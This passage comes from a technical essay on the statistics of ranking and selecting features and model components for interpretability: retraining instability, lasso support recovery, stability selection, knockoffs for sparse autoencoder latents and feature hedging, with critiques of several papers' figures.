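They then trained 20 tree models on each of 77 public datasets. They counted a dataset as unstable if any pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 had a flip rate above 10%. By this standard, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The proportion was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

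The survey shows that flips are common, but the 68% figure is hard to interpret because a single unstable pair is enough to count a whole dataset as unstable, which gives datasets with many features far more chances to qualify. The paper calls the figure a conservative lower bound because 20 models can miss an unstable pair, but they can also produce false alarms. A pair with a true flip rate of 5% would exceed the threshold in about 7.5% of such experiments, so a dataset with dozens of these pairs could easily count as unstable by chance. The paper gives the survey's statistical power as 60% in one passage and 32% in another. For simulations with a correlation of 0.9 and true effects that differ by 0.2, one table gives a flip rate of 48% and another gives zero. The paper is an unreviewed preprint, and these numbers need checking before anyone relies on them.

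### Averaging and reporting ties

Since a ranking can't have all three properties, Caraker and colleagues give up totality. Their method, DASH, trains M models with different random seeds and averages each feature's score over them. For each pair, it then compares the average difference with its standard error:

Z = |average difference| / (standard deviation of the difference / √M)

If Z is below 1.96, the method reports a tie. For example, with 25 models, an average difference of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.10, Z is 1, so the two features share a rank.

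On simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging scores over 25 models cut the flip rate within correlated groups from 18.7% to 3.7%. Bootstrapping the SHAP values of a single model left the rate at 18.8%, because it addresses only the error in estimating that model's scores. Averaging helps when the features' true average scores differ. If they are equal, the difference between the two averages is as likely to be positive as negative, however many models are averaged, so only the tie rule prevents an arbitrary order.

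When two features' scores differ only slightly, ranking them reliably can require averaging over many models. By the paper's formula, keeping the flip rate down to 5% takes about 2.71 × (standard deviation / average difference)² models, or about 120 for worst perimeter and worst area. The paper reports that the flip rate for this pair was still 30% with 25 models but zero with 50. The zero is probably an artefact, because only 50 models were available and every average over 50 therefore used the same ones. The paper's approximation gives a flip rate of about 14% at that size.

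Ties also complicate the choice of a shortlist. The tenth-ranked feature may tie with the eleventh, and the eleventh with the twelfth, while the tenth and twelfth differ significantly. A strict top-10 list would then include the tenth feature and exclude the eleventh, although the data show no significant difference between them. Someone inspecting components could include everything that ties with the last entry, but the list would be longer.

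### One fixed model

The theorem concerns rankings that must hold for every retrained model. A ranking for one fixed model only has to agree with that model's scores, so it can be both faithful and total. Caraker and colleagues likewise distinguish explaining a particular model from explaining what a training procedure tends to produce. For debugging a deployed model, they recommend reporting its own SHAP values, with a warning about instability, alongside the average.

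One of their experiments compared instability across retrained models with instability within a single model. They trained 20 neural networks on the breast tumour data, and 87% of feature pairs had flip rates above 10%. They then kept one network fixed and recomputed its approximate SHAP values 20 times with different background samples, which supply the values of absent features. Only 11% of pairs were unstable with 50 background examples, and 4% with 200. Worst perimeter and worst area swapped ranks in 40% of cases across retrained networks but never within the fixed one. The instability within one model was mostly sampling error, which more computation reduced. With random subsampling turned off, their tree models were identical under every seed, so there were no flips.

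The theorem therefore provides no evidence that one model's scores are arbitrary once a researcher has chosen the counterfactual and the share of components to ablate.

Averaging over retrained models is also harder for components than for input features, because different heads can perform the same role in different training runs, so the heads would have to be matched first. The paper's only test on a language model avoids this problem by ranking tokens. Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, with five seeds and compared how much attention neighbouring tokens received. The order was unstable for 14.5% of adjacent pairs, a result they call preliminary.

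For someone studying a fixed model, the tie rule is more useful than the retraining. The rule works just as well on score differences across independently drawn sets of prompts or masks, where the components stay the same. If two latents' scores are too close to separate, a researcher can inspect both.

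## What the lasso shows about selection

A least-squares fit gives almost every component a nonzero coefficient, so researchers still have to decide where to cut the list. The lasso, which Robert Tibshirani proposed in 1996, builds the selection into the regression. Given n prompts with activations xᵢ and outcomes yᵢ, it chooses the coefficients b that minimise

(1/2n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ·b)² + λ Σⱼ |bⱼ|

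The first term is the squared error, and the second is a penalty of λ per unit of coefficient. Suppose every predictor has mean 0 and variance 1. Raising a coefficient from zero to a small value t reduces the first term by about t times the predictor's covariance with the residual, which is the part of the outcome that the current fit doesn't explain. It also adds λt to the second term. So a predictor enters the model only if its covariance with the residual is larger than λ in absolute size. When λ is very high, the model has no predictors. As λ falls, predictors enter in an order that ranks them, and the resulting sequence of models is called the lasso path.

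Interpretability researchers use the lasso for sparse probing, which predicts a label (such as whether a text is in French) from the activations of a few neurons or SAE latents. The lasso can pick those few from thousands of candidates. Statisticians have worked out in detail when the lasso makes the correct selection, but nobody has done the same for most component rankings.

### Good predictions from the wrong variables

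A lasso fit can predict new outcomes well, estimate the coefficients accurately, or achieve support recovery, which means selecting exactly the variables whose true coefficients are not zero. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, point out that neither accurate coefficients nor support recovery guarantees the other. For example, an estimate of 0.001 for a true coefficient of zero is very accurate, but it still selects an irrelevant variable.

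Researchers often choose λ by cross-validation, picking the value that best predicts held-out data. This λ tends to be too small for selecting variables. A small λ shrinks the real effects less, which helps prediction, but the model also includes variables that correlate with the residual by chance.

Nouraie and Muller (2024), in *On the Selection Stability of Stability Selection and Its Applications*, tested how reproducible the lasso's selections are at different penalties. They simulated 50 samples of 500 variables, of which only two mattered, and ran the lasso on 500 random halves of the data. At the penalty λ with the lowest cross-validation error, agreement between the selections was poor (below 0.4, where 1 is perfect). A sparse probe with excellent held-out accuracy could therefore select quite different neurons when fitted to another half of the same texts.

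### A component that tracks two causes

Even with unlimited data, the lasso can select the wrong variables. Suppose the outcome is y = βx₁ + βx₂ + noise, where β is positive and x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated. A third variable, x₃, has no effect on the outcome but correlates with each of the other two at r = 0.6.

The covariance of y with x₁ is β, and so is its covariance with x₂. Its covariance with x₃ is 2rβ = 1.2β, because x₃ shares something with both causes. As λ falls, x₃ therefore enters first. The coefficients with unlimited data are:

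| λ | Coefficients of x₁ and x₂ (each) | Coefficient of x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2β or more | 0 | 0 |
| β | 0 | 0.2β |
| 0.7β | 0 | 0.5β |
| 0.35β | 0.5β | 0.25β |
| 0.07β | 0.9β | 0.05β |

No value of λ selects x₁ and x₂ alone. In the last row, the coefficients of the real causes are within 10% of their true values and the prediction error is about 0.5% of the signal's variance, but the lasso still selects the wrong set of variables.

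The lasso selects x₃ because x₃ can replace x₁ and x₂ with a smaller penalty. One unit of x₃ can replace roughly 0.6 units of x₁ plus 0.6 units of x₂, and it adds λ to the penalty where they would add 1.2λ. The substitution adds some squared error, but for a small enough amount of x₃ the reduction in penalty is always larger.

Zhao and Yu's irrepresentable condition rules out such substitutes. To check it for an irrelevant variable, regress that variable on all the relevant ones, give each resulting weight the sign of the relevant variable's true coefficient, and add them up. The total must lie strictly between −1 and 1 for every irrelevant variable. In symbols,

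|C₂₁ C₁₁⁻¹ sign(β₁)| < 1

where C₁₁ contains the correlations among the relevant variables, C₂₁ contains those between irrelevant and relevant variables, and β₁ contains the relevant variables' true coefficients. In the example the total is 2r, so the condition requires r to be below 0.5.

Zhao and Yu prove that, with a fixed number of variables and growing data, the condition is almost necessary and sufficient for the lasso to select the right variables with the right signs. If every total stays below 1 by some fixed margin, the probability of doing so approaches 1. If the condition fails, that probability does not approach 1, even with the best λ chosen for each dataset after the fact.

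A neural network could easily contain something like x₃. Suppose two neurons drive a behaviour and a third receives a noisy sum of their activations, but the third neuron's output doesn't affect the behaviour. Both the lasso and a ranking by single correlations would put the third neuron first, even though ablating it would change nothing. A shortlist of one would contain the same wrong neuron in every repetition, and more data would only make that result more consistent. Least squares would do better because, with enough prompts, it gives the third neuron a coefficient close to zero.

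Pairwise correlations with the causes aren't enough to tell whether the condition holds:

- If the behaviour depended on x₁ − x₂ instead, the two weights would cancel and x₃ would stay out.
- If the two causes also had a correlation of 0.6 with each other, the weights would fall to 0.375 each. They would add up to 0.75, which satisfies the condition.
- With ten uncorrelated causes that all have positive coefficients, a correlation of just over 0.1 with each would be enough to violate it.

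In practice, researchers can't check the condition directly because they would need to know which variables are relevant. Meinshausen and Yu (2008) warn in *Lasso-Type Recovery of Sparse Representations for High-Dimensional Data* that data can easily violate it. But the condition holds in a mask regression with independent masks, because the on/off indicators are uncorrelated apart from chance.

### How much data the lasso needs

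Even when the predictors are uncorrelated, the lasso needs enough data. Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, considers s relevant variables among p candidates, with independent, normally distributed predictors. The lasso's chance of recovering the support with the right signs changes sharply at a sample size of about

n = 2s·log(p − s) + s + 1

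where log is the natural logarithm. In large problems, the chance approaches 1 above this size and 0 below it. With 20 relevant variables among 10,000, the first term is about 370 and the whole formula gives 389. Doubling the number of candidates raises the requirement only to 417, but doubling the number of relevant variables raises it to 778.

A rough argument shows where the formula comes from. The penalty shrinks each selected coefficient by about λ, which leaves part of the variable's effect in the residual. Each irrelevant variable correlates slightly with this residual by chance, and their covariance has a standard deviation of about λ√(s/(n − s)). The largest of p − s such covariances is typically about √(2 log(p − s)) standard deviations from zero. The lasso excludes every irrelevant variable only if this largest value is below λ, which rearranges to n > 2s·log(p − s) + s.

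Support recovery also requires every relevant effect to be clearly larger than the covariances that irrelevant variables have with the noise by chance. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and there are 400 prompts. An irrelevant variable's covariance with the noise then has a standard deviation of 0.05, and the largest of 9,980 such covariances is typically around 0.2. A λ high enough to exclude that variable also excludes any relevant variable with a coefficient below about 0.2.

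The lasso can require far more data when predictors are correlated. Wainwright's guarantee for this case multiplies the first term by at least 1/ε², where ε is the margin by which the irrepresentable condition holds. If r is 0.4 in the example with two causes, the total is 0.8 and ε is 0.2, so the multiplier is at least 25. The guarantee gives a sufficient amount of data, but less may be enough.

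If only 1,000 latents in a dictionary of 2 million affected the output, and their effects simply added, mask regression would need about 30,000 masks with the lasso by this formula, compared with at least 2 million with least squares. This estimate is optimistic because on/off masks are not normally distributed and interactions between latents act as extra noise.

### Mistakes near the top of the list

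Wainwright's threshold concerns perfect selection, but someone choosing components to inspect can tolerate a few errors, especially late in the ranking. *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path* (Su, Bogdan and Candès, 2015) shows that errors often come early.

The paper's main simulation has 1,000 independent predictors and 1,010 samples. Of the predictors, 200 have a true coefficient of 4, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, so the effects are very strong. Ranking by least-squares estimates puts all 200 relevant predictors first with near certainty. Over 100 runs, the first irrelevant predictor entered the lasso path after an average of only about 32 relevant ones. By the time all 200 relevant predictors had entered, so had between 22 and 54 irrelevant ones, which made up 15% of the selection on average.

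The formula for chance covariance gives about the same number. With s = 200 and n = 1,010, the standard deviation of the chance covariance is about 0.5λ, so λ is about two standard deviations, which a normal variable exceeds in absolute size about 4.4% of the time. That is 35 of the 800 irrelevant predictors, or 15% of a list of 235.

Stronger effects don't help, because selecting only part of the list then requires a larger λ, and the extra shrinkage leaves more of the effects unexplained. Su and colleagues prove that when a fixed share of the predictors is relevant, the lasso path has an unavoidable trade-off between missed variables and false ones, even without noise. Penalizing the number of nonzero coefficients instead of their size avoids the problem because it causes no shrinkage, but finding the best fit can take an exponential amount of computation.

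The problem is milder when very few variables matter. With 18 strong effects among 1,000 predictors and 250 samples, the average share of false selections was 13.4% once the lasso had selected all 18. Without noise, the share was 1.7%, and the lasso selected exactly the right variables in 75% of runs. Wainwright's formula gives 267 as the number of samples needed in this case, slightly more than the 250 used.

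Ranking predictors by their single correlations with the outcome has a similar weakness, as Su and colleagues also show. The effects of the other relevant predictors act as noise in each correlation. In the 200-of-1,000 simulation, an irrelevant predictor would outrank a relevant one in roughly one pair in ten. This matters for sparse probing, where scoring each neuron separately is a quick way to narrow down the candidates. Switching to logistic regression, the usual choice for yes/no labels, doesn't remove the shrinkage problem either.

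This problem is less serious for short lists. On average, about 32 relevant predictors entered before the first mistake, so a top-10 list from the same simulation would often have been free of errors, but it would have contained only 5% of the relevant predictors.

### Does the lasso keep one variable from each correlated group?

Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, originally wrote that the lasso tends to select only one variable from a group when the correlations within the group are very high. This claim is often repeated without those qualifications. Caraker and colleagues, for example, state that the lasso selects exactly one variable and drops the rest whenever the correlation is positive.

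The strong version is wrong even in the simplest case. Suppose two variables have the same true coefficient β and a correlation of ρ. With unlimited data and λ below β(1 + ρ), both lasso coefficients are

β − λ/(1 + ρ)

If β = 1, ρ = 0.9 and λ = 0.1, both coefficients are about 0.95. By symmetry, the two variables enter at the same λ, so the lasso never keeps only one of them, whatever the penalty.

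If the true coefficients satisfy β₁ > β₂ > 0, the lasso drops only the second variable when λ is between β₂(1 + ρ) and β₁ + ρβ₂. The width of this range is β₁ − β₂, which doesn't depend on the correlation ρ. With coefficients of 0.30 and 0.25 and a correlation of 0.95, the range is from 0.49 to 0.54, and the lasso keeps both variables at any smaller penalty.

Correlation matters when the data are limited. The lasso then subtracts λ/(1 + ρ) from the two least-squares estimates instead of the true coefficients, and drops a variable whose estimate is too small. High correlation makes the separate estimates very noisy, so one of them often falls below the cut-off by chance. For true coefficients of 0.30 and 0.25, with 1,000 prompts, a noise variance of 1 and λ = 0.1, the results are:

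| Correlation | Lasso drops the weaker variable | Lasso drops the stronger variable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.3% | under 0.1% |
| 0.95 | 2.5% | 0.7% |
| 0.99 | 19% | 13% |
| 0.999 | 39% | 36% |

The claim is roughly right for near-duplicates and becomes more accurate as the penalty rises. In the last row, the surviving variable is chosen almost at random. For exact duplicates, the lasso has no unique solution. Zou and Hastie show that any division of the total coefficient between the two fits equally well and incurs the same penalty, so the result depends on the software. If a sparse probe selects one of two latents with nearly identical activations, the other may well be just as relevant.

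Zou and Hastie proposed the elastic net as a remedy. It adds a second penalty on the squared coefficients. The lasso penalty is the same whether a total of 0.55 goes to one variable or is split between two, but the sum of squares falls from 0.30 to 0.15 if the split is equal, so the second penalty favours splitting the total. Zou and Hastie prove that the gap between two coefficients of the same sign is at most proportional to √(2(1 − ρ))/λ₂, where ρ is the correlation between the two variables and λ₂ is the strength of the squared penalty. The gap therefore disappears as the correlation approaches 1. Zhou (2013), in *On grouping effect of elastic net*, extends the bound to coefficients of opposite signs.

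Adding the penalty (λ₂/2) Σ bⱼ² with λ₂ = 0.1 to the example with a correlation of 0.99 practically eliminates the 32% chance of dropping one of the variables, but it doesn't make their order more reliable. The penalty shrinks the real difference between the coefficients and the error in that difference by the same factor, so the weaker variable still ranks first in about 46% of repetitions.

The elastic net can also select irrelevant variables. Suppose the true coefficients are 0.55 and 0, and the correlation is still 0.99. With unlimited data and the same penalties, the elastic net gives the variables coefficients of 0.24 and 0.19, whereas the lasso correctly keeps only the first variable. The elastic net's shortlist is more reproducible than the lasso's, but one of its two variables is irrelevant. The elastic net suits cases where the group is of interest, as in Zou and Hastie's example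 of genes in the same biological pathway.

The squared penalty also removes the lasso's limit on how many variables can be selected. When there are more candidates than samples, the lasso can select no more variables than samples, so a lasso probe trained on 500 texts could select at most 500 latents.

### From regressions to component rankings

Any ranking based on ordinary activations may select a component that is merely correlated with the real causes. Single-component ablation avoids this error because overwriting a component that nothing relevant uses leaves the output unchanged. It also avoids noise from other components' effects, since the runs with and without ablation use the same prompt. Mask regression also avoids selecting merely correlated components, but other components' effects add noise to its estimates, so it still needs enough masks.

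The neurons that a sparse probe selects still need an ablation test. The probe is an observational regression, so even perfect support recovery would only identify neurons that predict the label. The test should also include unselected neurons that are near-duplicates of selected ones, preferably ablating them together.

The theory also assumes that the outcome is a linear function of the predictors, which is false when components are redundant. In the running example, y = min(1, a + b) + 0.4c, masks that ablate 10% of components give coefficients of 0.1 for a and b and 0.4 for c. Scaling the on/off indicators to a variance of 1 multiplies these by 0.3, giving 0.03, 0.03 and 0.12. A lasso with λ = 0.05 would then keep c and drop both a and b, although all three are relevant. This happens even with independent masks and unlimited data, so neither correlation nor sampling error causes it.

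Proofs for non-linear models exist, but they need strong assumptions. Dinh and Ho (2020), in *Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso*, prove that a modified lasso selects the right inputs to a neural network, given enough data. This lasso penalises all the weights leaving an input as a group, so that they reach zero together, and it penalises inputs more heavily if their weights were small in an initial fit. The proof covers only networks with a single hidden layer and one specific activation function. It also assumes that the network that generated the data has no duplicate hidden units, including pairs that differ only in sign.

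True sparsity, meaning that most coefficients are exactly zero, is another doubtful assumption. Many components of a language model probably have small but nonzero effects, in which case almost nothing on a shortlist would count as a false discovery under the strict definition. Su and colleagues note that weak effects make the lasso's error rate look better for this reason. A researcher who wants to exclude trivial effects has to decide how large an effect must be to count, and the theorems about exact support recovery don't provide that threshold.

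Finally, the theory assumes that the candidate list contains the real causes. If x₁ and x₂ are missing from the earlier example, x₃ gets a coefficient of 1.2β, less the penalty, and the fit doesn't show that x₃ is only a proxy for them. SAE latents are especially vulnerable to this problem because the dictionary leaves part of the model's activations unexplained, and the real cause may be in that part. Neurons have a similar problem if the model represents a concept as a direction spread across hundreds of them, since no short list of neurons would then be correct.

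## Putting an error rate on a shortlist

Lasso theory gives conditions under which a selection will be exactly right, but a researcher with a shortlist usually just wants to know how many of its entries are likely to be wrong. That number can be large because of multiple testing. If a researcher tests 32,768 SAE latents for association with a label, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 1,640 latents will pass even if none of them is related to the label. Dividing the 5% by the number of tests keeps the chance of even one false alarm to at most 5%, but then only very strong effects pass.

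Someone who can tolerate a few wasted inspections can use a looser standard. Stability selection limits the expected number of false entries on the list, while knockoffs limit the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of entries that are false.

### Stability selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, proposed rerunning a selection method on random halves of the data and keeping whatever it selects consistently. With the lasso, the steps are:

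1. Draw a random half of the prompts, without replacement.
2. Lower the lasso's penalty until q variables have entered, and record them.
3. Repeat this about 100 times, and compute the share of halves in which the lasso selected each variable.
4. Keep the variables whose share is at least a threshold π, usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

With p candidates, the expected number of irrelevant variables on the final list is at most

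q² / ((2π − 1)p)

For 5,000 latents, q = 50 and π = 0.9, the bound is 2,500/(0.8 × 5,000), or about 0.6. It assumes that the lasso does no worse than random guessing and is equally likely to select each irrelevant variable.

Under these assumptions, the lasso selects a given irrelevant variable from a random half with probability at most q/p, here 0.01. Two halves that share no prompts are independent, so the chance that both select the variable is at most 0.0001. A variable that passes the threshold is missing from at most 10% of halves, so both halves must select it in at least 80% of splits. Since both halves select an irrelevant variable in at most 0.0001 of splits on average across datasets, they can do so in 80% of splits for at most 0.0001/0.8 = 0.000125 of datasets. Over 5,000 variables, the expected number of irrelevant variables that pass is at most 0.625.

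The bound limits the expected number of false entries rather than their share of the list. An expected 0.6 false entries matters little on a list of 30 but a lot on a list of two.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested the bound on real predictors from two genetics datasets with simulated outcomes, so they knew which variables were relevant. Stability selection found almost as many relevant variables as the cross-validated lasso. It selected far fewer irrelevant ones, and their number stayed close to the intended limit. Meinshausen and Bühlmann give that limit as 2.5, but their formula gives 4 for the settings they describe.

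The assumption that the lasso treats irrelevant variables alike fails for the earlier example of x₃, which has no effect but correlates at 0.6 with each of two real causes. The lasso selects x₃ from nearly every half, so x₃ passes any threshold. To address this, Meinshausen and Bühlmann propose the randomised lasso, which changes each variable's penalty at random in every fit. Suppose each penalty doubles with probability 1/2. The lasso selects x₃ because it can substitute for the two causes at a lower total penalty. That advantage disappears when x₃'s penalty doubles, unless both causes' penalties double too. With plenty of data and a small base penalty, x₃ is therefore left out of 3/8 of the fits and selected in the other 62.5%, which is below a threshold of 0.9 but above one of 0.6.

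*Variable selection with error control* (Shah and Samworth, 2011) avoids both assumptions by changing what counts as an error. The method draws the halves in pairs, so that the two halves in each pair don't overlap, and bounds the expected number of selected variables whose chance of selection from a random half is at most q/p. The formula is the same, but x₃ no longer counts as an error because the lasso selects it so often.

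They also tighten the bound by assuming that, for each such variable, the share of pairs in which both halves select it has a single-peaked distribution. With 50 pairs, this lowers the limit in the worked case from 0.625 to about 0.22. A stronger assumption about the distribution's shape tightens the bound further, which allows a lower threshold and a longer list. On 62 tissue samples with 1,908 genes, limiting the expected errors to 0.5 left an average of 1.1 genes under the original bound and 5.1 under the tightest one. The error in telling tumours from normal tissue fell from about 22% to 16%.

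Stability selection works with any selection rule, so a researcher could take the top 50 components by average ablation score on each half of the prompts. Shah and Samworth's bound would then limit how many components pass even though they rarely make such a top 50. The bound concerns reproducibility, not relevance, so even a ranking of heads by layer number would pass.

Drawing new halves also varies only the prompts. *Measuring the Stability of Learned Features* (Sankaran, 2021) separates the stability of a selection from the stability of the features an algorithm has learned. It uses different samples for learning and selecting. Using the same samples for both would make features appear more important than they are.

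### Split votes

Near-duplicates can both miss the threshold even if the lasso always selects one of them. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.99, the lasso kept the weaker variable in 81% of repetitions and the stronger one in 87%. If each half has as many prompts as that example, both would typically miss a threshold of 0.9. Under a high penalty, the lasso selects each of two interchangeable latents about 50% of the time, so even a threshold of 0.6 would usually exclude both.

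Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, prove a version of this. In their model, the outcome depends on a hidden variable and, slightly less strongly, on an observed one. The lasso is given the observed variable and two equally good proxies for the hidden one, and the first two variables to enter are selected. As the data grow and the proxies become more accurate, each proxy's expected share tends to 1/2 and the observed variable's share tends to 1. The theorem covers only a narrow range of effect sizes, because if the hidden variable matters much more than the observed one, both proxies may enter before it.

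They also simulated ten proxies, each correlated at 0.9 with the hidden variable, alongside ten weaker relevant variables and 80 irrelevant ones. Any single proxy would have predicted the outcome better than any of the non-proxy variables, but many of the weaker relevant variables had higher shares. Shapley values have the same problem when several copies divide the credit for one mechanism.

The randomised lasso makes vote splitting worse. When two near-duplicates have different penalties, the one with the lower penalty replaces the other. If each penalty doubles with probability 1/2, each latent has the higher penalty in a quarter of the fits, so it is selected in at most about 75% of them. Randomisation that keeps a substitute like x₃ off the shortlist can therefore also remove both members of a relevant pair.

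Greedy pruning can split votes even without a lasso. In the running example, y = min(1, a + b) + 0.4c, if the order of testing varies at random between reruns, a and b each survive half of the time, while c always survives.

### Selecting clusters

Meinshausen and Bühlmann mention counting how often the lasso selects at least one variable from a set. Faletto and Bien develop this into a method that ranks clusters of correlated variables by this frequency. In the example with a correlation of 0.99, the lasso always keeps at least one of the pair, so the pair's frequency is 100%. Faletto and Bien prove that, with enough data, the cluster of proxies in their two-proxy model ranks at least as high as the weaker variable.

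The error bound also applies to clusters of variables, but grouping makes it looser. If the 5,000 latents form 1,000 clusters and each half still selects 50 of them, the bound rises from 0.6 to 2,500/(0.8 × 1,000) = 3.1. Selecting about 22 clusters per half would bring it back to 0.6.

Large clusters are also more likely to be selected by chance. If each of 100 irrelevant latents has an independent 1% chance of selection, at least one is selected from about 63% of halves. The bound doesn't cover such a cluster, because it applies only to clusters with a low chance of selection.

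Bühlmann, Rütimann and colleagues (2012), in *Correlated variables in regression*, cluster the variables before selecting any. They then run either the lasso on one representative per cluster, such as the average of its members, or the group lasso, which keeps or drops whole clusters. Averaging two highly correlated latents keeps their sum and discards their difference, whose coefficient the data barely determine. But the average is useless if the behaviour depends on the difference. A selected cluster still needs joint ablation, because latents that activate together need not be redundant.

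A researcher can also measure the stability of the whole selected set. Nouraie and Muller use a measure by Nogueira and colleagues:

stability = 1 − (average variance of the variables' selections) / ((k/p)(1 − k/p))

Here each variable is scored 1 if it is selected in a given half and 0 if not, and k is the average number selected. The denominator is the variance that random lists of the same size would have, so the measure is about 0 for random selection and 1 when every half gives the same list. Values above 0.75 count as excellent. Nouraie and Muller choose the smallest penalty at which the measure reaches 0.75. That penalty fixes q, and the bound then limits the expected number of false entries at each threshold π.

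Votes can split even when stability is high. Suppose each half selects 50 of 5,000 latents. Forty are always the same, and each of the other ten places goes at random to one of two interchangeable latents. The stability is then 0.90, but a selection-frequency threshold of 0.9 for individual latents removes all ten pairs. The measure also can't detect consistent mistakes, and selecting x₃ every time would raise it.

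### Knockoffs

The knockoff method, which Barber and Candès introduced in 2015, adds a synthetic copy of every variable as a control. Swapping any set of variables with their copies must leave the joint distribution unchanged, so the copies have the same correlations as the originals. The copies must also carry no information about the outcome beyond what the originals provide.

The researcher then fits one model, such as a lasso, to the originals and copies together, and compares the coefficient bⱼ of each original with its copy's coefficient b̃ⱼ:

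Wⱼ = |bⱼ| − |b̃ⱼ|

A variable is null if it adds no information about the outcome once the other variables are known. The model cannot tell a null variable from its copy, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many of the large positive ones are false. To keep the FDR at or below a target such as 0.1, the researcher selects every variable with W ≥ t, where t is the smallest threshold that satisfies

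(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

If 40 variables have W ≥ t and three have W ≤ −t, the ratio is (1 + 3)/40 = 0.1, and all 40 go on the list. Because of the 1 in the numerator, a target of 0.1 gives either an empty list or one with at least ten variables.

Unlike the definition of an error in stability selection, this one counts selecting x₃ as an error, because x₃ adds nothing once the two causes are known. But it also makes exact duplicates null, since neither adds anything once the other is known.

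Near-duplicates are not strictly null, but the method has little power to find them. If every variable has a variance of 1, the correlation between a variable and its copy is 1 − sⱼ, so a larger sⱼ makes the two easier to tell apart. Liao, Shi and Xie (2026), in *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe a common choice that sets every sⱼ to twice the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, up to a maximum of 1. A single pair with a correlation of 0.99 makes that eigenvalue at most 0.01, so every variable has a correlation of at least 0.98 with its copy. By the earlier formula for two correlated predictors, a correlation of 0.98 makes the variance of the difference between the variable's coefficient and its copy's 50 times what it would be without correlation.

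Choosing a separate sⱼ for each variable can protect the other variables, but not the pair. All the correlations must be mutually consistent, which limits sⱼ to 0.02 for each variable in the pair, or to about 0.04 for one and 0 for the other.

### Knockoffs for SAE latents

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) applied knockoffs to an SAE with 32,768 latents on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The task was to predict whether each of 4,096 sentences from SST-2, a set of film reviews, was labeled positive or negative. Enkhbayar kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation, made a knockoff copy of each, and fitted a logistic regression with a lasso penalty to all 1,024 variables. At a target FDR of 0.1, the method selected 129 latents. Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the 512 carry information about sentiment and that the other 75%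 are noise or spurious correlations.

The guarantee depends on how well the copies match the originals. The paper claims not to assume normality, but it draws the copies from a normal distribution with the latents' means and covariances. SAE activations are often exactly zero and usually can't be negative, while copies drawn this way are almost never zero and can be negative. The latent with the third-highest W is active on only 5.2% of inputs. Swapping a latent like that with its copy would visibly change the data, which breaks the first condition. The W values of null latents might then not be symmetric, and the true FDR could be above or below 0.1.

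The filter that chose the 512 most active latents didn't use the labels, so it doesn't by itself invalidate the FDR guarantee. But it left 98.4% of the dictionary untested. A latent that activates at 10 on 1% of inputs has the same average activation as one that activates at 0.2 on half of them, so the filter can easily discard rare but specific latents. A selected latent may also be only a proxy for one the filter removed.

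The claim about noise doesn't follow from the method. FDR control limits false selections but doesn't measure how many relevant latents the method missed, and near-duplicates are especially easy to miss. Enkhbayar also interprets the most negative W values as signs of misleading latents, although null latents produce negative values half the time by design.

Enkhbayar reports, as evidence of a clear separation, that the average W of the selected latents is 5.4 times the average absolute W of the rest. But the method selects latents for their high W, and taking the top 25% of draws from a single normal distribution centred on zero would already give a ratio of about 2.

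All the results come from one random seed. A new draw of the copies would change the W values and perhaps the list, so the study doesn't show that the 129 latents are reproducible. Liao and colleagues address some of this randomness by training their model many times and keeping the variables that win a vote, but near-duplicates could split the votes. The FDR is an average over repetitions, so even a valid guarantee would allow more than 10% of a particular list to be false. Enkhbayar's suggested claim that at most 10% of the 129 are false is therefore too strong.

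The reported accuracy of 77.4% was measured on the training sentences, and the paper is inconsistent about the classifier's inputs. According to a figure caption, the classifier used only the selected latents, but according to the main text it used all the originals and copies. The difference matters because a classifier with many inputs can fit random labels. On 4,096 sentences with random labels, an unpenalised linear classifier would reach about 72% training accuracy with 1,024 inputs and about 57% with 129. The lasso penalty would lower these figures, but only accuracy on new sentences would show how well the latents predict the labels.

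### Predicting a label and driving the output

Even a flawless version of this study would show only that the selected latents help to predict the label, as is true of any sparse probe. SST-2's labels record people's judgements of the reviews, and the analysis never uses Pythia's output. A latent that responds to the word "masterpiece" could predict a positive label very well even if no later part of the model used it. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the association need not be causal and suggests combining knockoffs with interventions.

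Enkhbayar also argues that ablation studies need to correct for multiple testing, since testing hundreds of components produces false alarms. The risk of false alarms is smaller than in a correlational study, because ablating an unused component never changes the output. They can arise by chance from components whose effects vary in sign between prompts and average out to zero.

Knockoffs suit mask regression much better than they suit ordinary activations. If a researcher switches each component on or off independently, a second set of random draws with the same probabilities provides perfect copies, so the researcher doesn't need to estimate a distribution. The copies are uncorrelated with the originals even when the components' activations are nearly identical. A selected component is one whose removal changes the output in at least some masks. In the running example, neither a nor b is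 null, because each matters whenever the other is off. When the masks ablate only 10% of components, though, their coefficients are much smaller, so they are harder to detect than c.

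## When the learned features themselves are unstable

Any ranking of SAE latents assumes that the latents correspond to what the model uses. If they don't, even a perfect scoring method ranks the wrong things. Correlated features can cause this mismatch. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, reconstructing activations cannot reliably separate them without further assumptions. Weaker correlations also cause problems if the dictionary is too small.

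### Hedging

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, describe latents that include part of a correlated feature that lacks its own latent. Their toy model has two features with perpendicular directions and an SAE with only one latent. They make feature A active on 25% of inputs and vary when feature B is active.

| When B is active | What the latent learns |
|---|---|
| On 20% of inputs, independently of A | A alone |
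| On 20% of inputs with A, never without it | A plus about a quarter as much B |
| On 20% of inputs with A and 10% of the rest | A plus some B, or A alone if the sparsity penalty is strong |
| On 10% of inputs with A and 20% of the rest | A minus some B |

With two latents, the SAE learned both features correctly in the last two cases, so hedging requires a shortage of latents as well as correlation.

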